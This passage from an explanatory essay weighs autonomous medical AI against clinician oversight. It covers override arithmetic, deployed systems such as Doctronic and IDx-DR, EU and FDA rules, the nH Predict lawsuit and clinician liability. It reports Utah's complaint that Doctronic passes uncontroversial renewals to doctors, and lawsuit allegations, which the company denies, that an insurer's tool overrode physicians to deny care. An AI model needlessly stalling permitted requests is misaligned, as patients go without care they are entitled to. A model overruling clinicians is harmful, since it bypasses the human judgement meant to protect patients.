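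Sánchez searched four databases up to 20 August 2026 and found no other direct evidence on whether doctors get worse at working without AI after using it. The finding therefore rests on one study of one procedure in one country. It still deserves attention because the study involved experienced doctors and real patients.

A hospital could find more adenomas overall even if its doctors lost some unaided skill. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 14.4 percentage points when doctors use it, as in the first trial, and lowers it by 6 points when they don't, as in Poland. The gain outweighs the loss if doctors use AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies. With the smaller gain from the second trial, the threshold is about 40%. These figures come from different countries and would not transfer exactly, but they suggest that a hospital would find fewer adenomas only if it used AI for a minority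 of its patients.

The calculation leaves out the adenomas that the software fails to mark. If doctors who have lost skill also notice fewer of those, doctor and AI together do worse in the only cases where they could outperform the AI alone.

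## When might AI be allowed to decide without a clinician?

If doctors sometimes do worse with an AI than the AI does alone, then their right to override it harms some patients. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* follows this argument to its conclusion. The opinion article appeared in August 2026 in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal.

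They claim that AI alone already matches or beats physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They also claim that once AI is reliably better at a task, a physician who corrects it tends to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, perhaps a lot of it, by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) give these figures from the studies they cite:

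| Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drew out the patient's complaint well (159 simulated consultations) | 97% | 50% |
| Prescribed appropriate treatment (same consultations) | 90% | 37% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first (complex cases) | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| Median time to reach the best insulin dose (real patients) | 15 days | over 56 days |

At least one comparison was unfair to the physicians. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system found the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

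Writing in *JAMA*, Emanuel and colleagues base their claim that physicians make AI worse on the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. They blame physicians' loss of skill and their tendency to distrust algorithms even when told that the algorithms are more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject find this distrust, which is strongest among experts. They also point to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes the same pattern as a challenge to the "fundamental theorem of informatics", which holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone.

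The article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, that language models remain unpredictable in some circumstances, and that a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. It dismisses an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Epocrates notes that newer models have since replaced those in the article's own evidence too, which probably strengthens the article's argument.

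Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI, and his father has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care. Their interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but the argument could still be right.

### What an override does to accuracy

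In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors, and that this becomes more likely as AI improves. For a yes/no decision, we can say exactly when he is right.

Let r be the share of cases in which the doctor overrides the AI, and p the share of those overrides that are correct. A correct override turns a wrong answer into a right one, and an incorrect override does the opposite, so

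change in accuracy = rp − r(1 − p) = r(2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is more than one half. (With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.)

Suppose a doctor overrides half of the AI's wrong outputs and 4% of its correct ones. This is what happens to 1,000 patients:

| Accuracy of AI alone | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | p | Accuracy with her overrides |
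|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 58% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 25 | 38 | 40% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 5 | 40 | 11% | 95.5% |

The clinician is equally careful in every row. As the AI becomes more accurate, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that she might wrongly override. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 93%, her overrides do more harm than good.

Automation bias lowers the share of AI errors that a reviewing clinician catches, while distrust of algorithms raises the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's warning that rushed health systems leave little room for careful oversight. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that patients can't rely on a clinician's review as a failsafe.

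But the table assumes that the doctor keeps overriding 4% of correct outputs however good the AI becomes. She could instead override it only when she has a specific reason, such as a fact missing from the record. If Peter's doctor rejects the software's advice because of his ibuprofen, her p may be well above one half even if the software is right about 99% of patients overall. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against overriding on a hunch than against all overriding.

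### When one error is worse than the other

Accuracy counts all errors equally, even when some do more harm than others. Suppose an AI decides which patients with diabetes should see an eye specialist, and missing a disease that threatens someone's sight is nine times as bad as an unnecessary appointment.

A doctor refers 20 patients whom the AI had cleared, and four of them have the disease. Only 20% of her overrides are correct, so she gets 12 fewer decisions right than the AI would have. But her overrides help overall, because preventing four missed cases, worth 36 units of harm, outweighs the 16 unnecessary appointments.

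In general, an override is worth making if

p > harm if the override is wrong / (harm if the override is wrong + harm if the AI is wrong)

The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, for adding a referral and 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, for cancelling one that the AI made. A hospital could therefore let doctors add referrals freely but require a second opinion before they cancel one. The AI could then sometimes overrule a single doctor, but only by keeping a referral, which is the safer choice.

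### How far the evidence reaches

Southwick quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who objects that the studies did not test real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blames on the lack of rules for approving, insuring and paying for AI that practises alone.

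Ranji also objects, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that better histories and diagnoses don't always make patients healthier, and he cites the Kenyan trial as an example. But that trial is weak evidence against autonomous AI, because the clinical officers made the decisions and often ignored the AI's advice.

Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given the right facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he doubted that patients could supply those facts themselves, citing a 2026 Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less well from laypeople's descriptions than from a clinical summary. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One turned the worst headache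 of a patient's life into a "bad headache". Someone who had that headache would be unlikely to describe it so mildly.

That criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own evidence, because the patients in the 159 simulated consultations were actors who didn't have the illnesses they described either.

Their best example is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 visits in which an AI questioned real patients by online chat and recommended treatment. The physicians could see the AI's recommendations, but their own were still worse. They may not have read the AI's recommendations, however, so the study may be weak evidence about physicians who consider the AI's view. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. Most patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, the experts judging the recommendations were not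 blinded, and the AI recommended nothing in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The result supports letting AI handle some common complaints, provided that somebody else handles the rest.

Wachter also argues that doctors do much more than diagnose and prescribe. He compares them to doormen, whom automatic doors were supposed to replace. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains that doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, so expensive buildings still have them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. Wachter's comparison is a good reason to keep doctors, but not necessarily to give them a veto, since a doctor can break bad news gently without having the power to change the AI's choice of drug.

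### Systems that already act alone

A few systems already make narrow decisions, or have permission to:

| System | What it decides | How a human becomes involved |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist now or have another test in a year | A specialist examines the patients it refers |
| UpDoc | The patient's insulin dose, within a clinician's settings | The clinician chooses the settings, and the software can tell the patient to seek help |
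| Doctronic | Whether to renew an existing prescription | The chatbot can transfer the patient to one of the company's doctors |

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites and reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 others unnecessarily. A specialist can correct an unnecessary referral, but nobody reviews a missed case until the patient's next test.

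Even so, the alternative for many patients is no eye examination at all. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, while only 22% of the others had their eyes examined within six months. The FDA has since cleared competing systems. This kind of AI has better evidence than the other two, but that evidence covers accuracy and completed examinations, not whether the AI saves patients' sight.

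*UpDoc* doses insulin within limits set by a clinician and can withhold its advice, according to Hindustan Times. The most relevant evidence is the 2023 insulin trial in the earlier table, which tested a similar voice-based system. It shows that software can adjust doses faster than occasional appointments, but with only 32 patients it was far too small to measure rare harms. The limits make a gross overdose less likely, though a maximum that was safe when set may be too high three months later for a patient who has stopped eating properly. UpDoc's FDA clearance doesn't show how patients fare in routine use.

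Doctronic's authority is the most disputed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved American programme in which AI can legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals. The chatbot asks about the patient's history, checks a pharmacy database and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or renewing controlled or addictive drugs.

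Suppose Peter started the anticoagulant and asks Doctronic to renew it six months later. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the 190 drugs on the list include blood thinners. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, worries about patients who have developed a stomach ulcer since their last prescription. The pharmacy database won't show the ibuprofen that Peter buys at the supermarket, so his safety depends on whether the chatbot asks about it and whether he remembers to mention it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers requiring access to patients' health records as a condition of the pilot. Those records could reveal an ulcer, but not Peter's ibuprofen.

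The published evidence is limited. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic told the state its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. AP describes a company paper, not independently reviewed, in which the AI's diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Neither figure comes from prescription renewals, which require judging whether an earlier decision is still right.

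Utah also required doctors to check the AI's first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, according to Becker's Hospital Review, or its first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If one renewal in 1,000 caused a serious bleed, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. The check can therefore catch frequent mistakes but would probably miss rare, dangerous ones.

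According to AP, doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, although the company expected these reviews to end soon. The system was therefore operating at level A2 on the scale of autonomy, with permission to move to A3. Eleven members of the licensing board had called for a halt in March, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Several drugs have since come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

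The head of Utah's AI office complains that Doctronic has been too cautious, often passing uncontroversial requests to doctors. With a blood thinner, that caution seems right, since an unnecessary conversation with a doctor is much less harmful than an internal bleed. But caution can also harm a patient if she waits so long that she runs out of tablets.

None of these systems received its authority because a trial showed it does better alone than with a clinician. They are justified by access and convenience as well as accuracy, so they don't directly test the *JAMA* argument.

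### Dividing the cases

A hospital doesn't have to choose between a doctor who can override everything and an AI that decides everything. It can give each of them the cases they handle better. A program can learn how to divide them from past cases by comparing how often the AI and the doctor were right at each level of the AI's score. Here are 1,000 invented scans:

| AI's score for disease | Scans | AI right | Radiologist right |
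|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 690 | 670 |
| Middle | 200 | 130 | 165 |
| High | 100 | 92 | 88 |
| All | 1,000 | 912 | 923 |

The radiologist does slightly better than the AI overall, but only because of the middle group. If the AI decides the low and high groups and *defers* to the radiologist on the rest, together they get 690 + 165 + 92 = 947 right, and she reads only 200 scans. She can't override a correct AI decision, because she sees only the scans the AI doesn't decide.

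CoDoC, from Google DeepMind, works in much this way. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of it on records from British breast screening. Compared with the usual two readers, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures were calculated from old scans, and in clinical use radiologists would see a higher proportion of difficult cases and might read them differently.

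Deferral also depends on the AI giving a low or middling score when it should. The X-ray network that recognised hospitals could give a confident score for the wrong reason, and CoDoC's method would then not send the case to the clinician who might notice the mistake.

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Rajpurkar and Topol propose a broader separation of roles in radiology. AI and radiologists could divide whole cases, as in CoDoC, or divide the steps within a case. For example, AI might gather the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterward. Both arrangements avoid having the two do the same task and then having to resolve disagreements. But mistakes by one can still affect the other's work. If the AI leaves a previous cancer out of the history, the radiologist may read the scan less suspiciously.

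Choosing the best performer for each step doesn't guarantee the best result either. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the individually best AI agents had a diagnostic accuracy of 67.7%, while another combination reached 77.4%. A hospital would have to test the whole arrangement, including the people in it.

### When conditions change for everyone

An AI that is accurate enough to act alone today may not be after the hospital buys a new scanner. When the AI was 95% accurate, the doctor in the earlier table reduced the number of correct decisions by 13 per 1,000 patients. If a distribution shift lowered the AI's accuracy to 70%, she would correct 150 errors and wrongly overrule 28 correct outputs, a net gain of 122 correct decisions. Her veto would be worth keeping if more than about one in ten patients were seen under those conditions.

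The veto therefore protects against possible failures, but it might be too burdensome for a well-tested system in a stable hospital. A less burdensome form would be to check a random sample of the AI's decisions and return all cases to doctors when errors rise. This works only if someone discovers the errors. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* points out that older decision tools assumed, at least in theory, that a human would check their outputs. With autonomous AI, the hospital has to organise that checking separately, and a missed disease may take years to discover.

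Errors by a single system also affect many patients in the same way. Suppose doctors make 2,000 errors a year among 100,000 patients and an AI normally makes 1,000, but a faulty update adds 3,000 before anyone notices. If this happens less than once every three years, the AI still makes fewer errors in total. But the extra errors may all fall on one group, as would have happened if all 78 hospitals in the pneumonia data had let a model send patients with asthma home. Different doctors make different mistakes, which gives colleagues a chance to notice them. However, one correction to a shared system can fix the problem everywhere.

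A shared system can also fail everywhere at once. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Those doctors will need regular practice, so a hospital may have to give them some cases that the AI could have handled better.

### Patients who have no doctor to ask

Wachter has described a future in which the best care is still shared between clinicians and algorithms, while most patients get only the algorithms. Rajiva Gupta, a consultant writing in the Hindustan Times, warns India against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. He wants hospitals to automate low-risk administration first and to give AI more clinical tasks only after testing it on Indian patients.

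If Emanuel and colleagues are right, patients treated by AI alone will get better diagnoses than wealthy patients who pay for a doctor, because the doctor will introduce mistakes. Keeping AI from people who have no doctor would then be a poor way to protect them. In a village without a clinic, AI should be compared with the care people get now, and even a system less accurate than a good doctor could help.

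The danger is that officials may treat AI as a reason not to provide anything else. All three systems already in use depend on clinicians. Someone has to set the insulin limits for UpDoc, and a doctor has to take Doctronic's difficult requests. An eye-screening program can refer a woman with diabetes to a specialist, but that won't save her sight if the nearest one is 300 kilometres away and she can't afford the bus.

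## Who has the last word in law and in practice?

UpDoc can adjust insulin doses because the FDA cleared it, and Doctronic can renew prescriptions because Utah approved a pilot. For most other medical AI, regulators rely on a person who can disagree with the software. European law requires someone to have the power to override it. In the United States, regulation depends largely on whether a clinician can check the reasons for the software's advice.

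### What Europe requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include any AI medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. That covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including software that reads scans.

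The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The developer must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
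- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires that someone be able to override a high-risk system, but that person need not be the treating clinician. If the bed-booking software counted as high-risk and refused to admit Ruth, the hospital could give the power to reverse the refusal to a bed manager instead of her doctor.

Article 14 of the Act also does not require a person to approve every output of a medical system, so an eye-screening system like IDx-DR could probably comply if someone monitored it and could reverse its results. By contrast, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

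Article 14 does not favour interpretable models. Its requirement about interpreting output comes closest, but it refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include a heat map. A developer can apparently sell a black-box model with a post-hoc explanation, even though clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had heat maps and still followed biased models.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. A table from FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, shows that the regulation moved the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to missing technical standards, guidance and facilities for assessing products.

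The rules could change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making medical-device law the main framework for these products and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. If that proposal passes, Article 14 in its present form may never apply to medical AI.

### What the FDA means by independent review

American law gives developers a reason to build software whose advice a clinician can check. Under a 2016 statute, software is not a medical device, and so escapes FDA review, if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how the agency interprets them:

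1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

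To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose and inputs, how they built and tested it, and what data they used. The software should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the disclosure requirements in the previous guidance, from 2022, seemed virtually impossible to meet. Developers also couldn't tell how much they had to reveal about proprietary methods.

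The 2026 guidance accepts a plain-language summary of a developer's general approach and lists machine learning as one such approach, so it doesn't require an interpretable model.

In one of the FDA's examples of inadequate disclosure, a hypothetical program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program still counts as a device because the doctor can't find out which information it took from the record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced its recommendations.

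Ruth's four-line score would pass that part of the test easily, because the features and points are the whole model. A black box with a list of feature contributions might pass too. Here is how the guidance would probably apply to software from earlier examples:

| Software | Device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's pneumonia score | Perhaps not | It uses single measurements, but the FDA might consider the decision urgent |
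| The network that reads Ruth's X-ray | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| The concept bottleneck model for Elena's mole | Yes | It analyses a medical image, even though the dermatologist can correct its concepts |
| An alarm for Iris's sepsis | Yes | It supports an urgent decision |
| A list of treatment options for Peter's irregular heartbeat | Probably not, with enough disclosure | He has time to discuss the options with his doctor |

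Readability therefore helps a developer avoid FDA review only when the software doesn't use images or signals and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons and automation bias increases under time pressure. By this reasoning, software that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that predicts one further ahead may not be.

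Under the guidance, software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction normally fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. For example, a program could recommend a single antibiotic, as long as the doctor treats it as something to consider. Like all FDA guidance, this describes the agency's current thinking and isn't binding.

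Under this exemption, the FDA doesn't review software if a doctor can review its reasons, so the doctor's check partly replaces the regulator's. That could work for something like the asthma rule, which doctors recognised as dangerous when they read it. It is less reassuring for a long list of contributions, because explanations did little to help dermatologists catch the AI's mistakes. The FDA asks whether a clinician is able to review the basis of a recommendation, which developers may sometimes need to test with users, but a clinician who is able to review it may not do so when busy.

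### When an insurer's software decides what to pay for

Both sets of rules concern software that helps people care for patients. An insurer can affect care by refusing to pay, without involving the doctor's software.

The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a program developed by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023 over coverage for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing facility. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private company provides the federal health insurance that mostly covers people over 65. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny coverage for care, in violation of the companies' own insurance agreements. The plaintiffs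 also allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The company denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. The spokesperson says it helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

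Suppose Ruth has such a plan and moves from a hospital to a nursing facility. Her doctor thinks she needs 30 days there, but a program predicts 17. If the insurer uses the prediction to start planning her return home but bases its payment decision on her actual progress, the program is advisory. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 because of the prediction, the program has in practice overruled her doctor. The doctor can still recommend 30 days, but Ruth has to leave or pay for the last 13 herself.

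A close match between predicted and actual stays could mean either that the program was deciding or that it predicted well. Cases in which the doctor wanted a longer stay than the program predicted would help distinguish the two. If payment ended on the predicted date in 95 of 100 such cases, the insurer would have to explain why its staff almost never agreed with the doctor.

Evidence of this sort may now emerge. In February 2025, the judge let some of the claims go ahead (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth must hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360. The company got an extra month, until 29 April, after telling the court that some records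 went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*).

The plaintiffs also want to sue on behalf of everyone affected, which needs the court's permission. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave them until 14 September to submit expert evidence for that request. In August, the two sides were arguing over the plaintiffs' claim that members overpaid for their insurance because of the alleged misconduct. UnitedHealth wants to raise a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the company could have raised this months earlier.

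So far, these rulings settle which claims can proceed and which documents the company must produce. The court has not found that nH Predict denied anyone care or that a denial was wrong. A decision may be some way off, since even the court's original schedule, from October 2025, allowed work with trial experts to continue until April 2027.

### State laws on automated denials

Some American states have legislated without waiting for the courts. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional with the relevant competence may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

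Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 on insurers' use of AI to deny coverage. Nebraska bars AI from being the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds, so an insurer can comply by adding a second reason or a human reviewer. Texas bars automated systems from making such a denial, even in part.

None of these laws gives the last word to the patient's own doctor. An insurer's physician in California can still refuse to pay for Ruth's 30 days, so that a person rather than a program overrules her doctor. That difference matters only if the physician considers the case, and one who signs 300 denials in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. State laws would also probably do little for the patients in the nH Predict case, because federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

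### Is the right to override real?

Doctors using clinical AI can face the same problem as that insurer's physician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in May 2026, note that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. They trace this approach to engineering and argue that it depends on the fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably find and correct the errors of complex software.

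Often there is no other check. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop emergency department risk scores locally, with no regulator involved, and that family doctors may use general-purpose language models that nobody has assessed as medical products. They contrast both with diagnostic AI in radiology, which regulators treat as a medical device.

A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen asks what a clinician would need for her oversight to protect patients. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions. She needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Setting them beside the two sets of rules shows some gaps:

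| Condition | Article 14 | FDA criteria for exempt software |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The developer describes the inputs, data and testing |
| Time | Not on the list | The decision must not be urgent |
| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | The software must not replace or direct her judgement |
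| Ability to intervene | Overseers can stop the system | Not on the list, since the software only gives advice |

Time is the condition the rules handle worst. The FDA judges whether a doctor has enough time by the type of decision. In one of its examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, and the FDA expects the doctor to have enough time to understand the guidelines behind them. This is reasonable for kidney failure in general, but it doesn't account for how much time doctors have in a particular clinic. A doctor with forty recommendations to review, at three minutes each, needs two hours. If the hospital gives her twenty minutes, she can examine only about seven, even though she has the right to override all forty.

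*The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* questions whether more training can give clinicians the knowledge they need. It argues that continual lessons in digital literacy add to doctors' workload and create a false sense of security, because doctors are still not software specialists. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that an endoscopist may also be unable to inspect the training data, change an update or detect a distribution shift by herself. That review adds a fifth condition, that the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable.

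### Errors that one clinician can't see

*Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), goes further and calls human oversight more symbolic than protective. Their reasons include the lack of time and freedom to question AI output, and that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale. They also argue that a single reviewer will fail to notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

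An organisation that collects results from many doctors can detect AI errors that even an attentive doctor could miss for years. Suppose an AI misses 10% of melanomas overall but 30% in older women with dark skin, and a dermatologist sees five such women with melanoma each year. The AI would miss an average of 1.5 of these cancers a year instead of the 0.5 expected at a 10% rate, a difference nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Across 100 such dermatologists, it would miss about 150 of 500 cancers instead of 50, and the organisation would see the problem immediately.

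Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, which is close to the participatory proposal. They also want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to bear more of the liability. They warn that constant human oversight is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have too many patients, and that relying on it might increase the risk. If the only officer in a clinic sees 80 patients a day and has to check every output, there could be nobody to look for errors anywhere else.

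It is harder to say how many hospitals look for such errors. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies in which almost all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI once it was in use. The article neither names nor links to the review, which remains untraced. Its headline claim that oversight "vanishes" when hospitals start using AI also goes beyond the review's finding, because studies that don't report continuing oversight may have left it out.

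*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely required. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, divides the work of governing medical AI among national bodies, hospitals and the individual provider, and argues that too much of it falls on the provider. He suggests that performance standards should account for how much clinicians and their working conditions vary. A hospital could apply this by testing a tool with its own tired, hurried staff instead of assuming an ideal reviewer.

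### Why the clinician gets the blame

If a clinician has the last word, she may also be legally responsible for the result. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, liken her to a heat sink, the part that draws heat away from a computer chip. She absorbs liability for a system whose design and data she doesn't control. They compare this to Tesla collisions in which Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver nominally in charge but with no time to act.

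Their legal analysis concerns England and Wales. Suppose software recommends an anticoagulant for Peter because of a fault in how it calculates bleeding risk. His doctor prescribes it, and he has a serious bleed. He has several possible claims:

| Against | What he would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| His doctor, with her employer paying | She was negligent | Fewest obstacles of the three |
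| The hospital itself | It was negligent as an organisation, such as in training its staff | He needs evidence about the whole system |
| The software company | The product was defective | He needs costly expert evidence, and the law may not count the software as a product |

English product liability law dates from 1987 and, as Lawton and colleagues explain, appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Where the law does apply, a court judges the product as it was when the company supplied it, so a faulty update sent out later may not count. The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A claim against the doctor avoids these problems, and her employer can afford to pay. But the employer pays only because a court has found her at fault, and that finding may trouble her long after the case.

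She could try to recover some of the money from the software company, but she would have to prove that the company was liable, which raises the same difficulties again, and its contract may rule out such claims.

In 2024, the European Union changed its rules by adopting a directive that treats software as a product. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive doesn't bind England, where Lawton and colleagues call for a similar reform.

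### The cost of disagreeing

A doctor can be liable for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied the second case using mock jurors in the United States. The jurors read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality, either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too or the radiologist hadn't used one. Telling jurors about the AI's error rate appeared to reduce this effect.

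Mock jurors read a short description and don't hear weeks of expert evidence, so the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, because the AI's warning is a simple thing for the patient's lawyer to point to.

It also gives radiologists a reason to defer to the AI. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 AI alarms and is right about 98 of them. Those 98 patients avoid further tests and probably never learn that there was an alarm. The other two have a cancer that she missed, and the record shows that the software flagged it. If she had followed all 100 alarms, the unnecessary tests would probably not have led to a lawsuit. If courts see only the two mistakes, her overrides look worse than they are.

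Interpretable models could strengthen or weaken a clinician's legal position. If the model's reasons are visible, she can defend an override by pointing to the reason she rejected, such as a low oxygen reading from a loose finger clip. But if she accepts the advice and the clip was loose, a court may more readily find that she should have noticed. That seems fair if she had time to look, but much less fair if the software displayed twenty feature contributions and she had a minute to read them.

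### Sharing the risk

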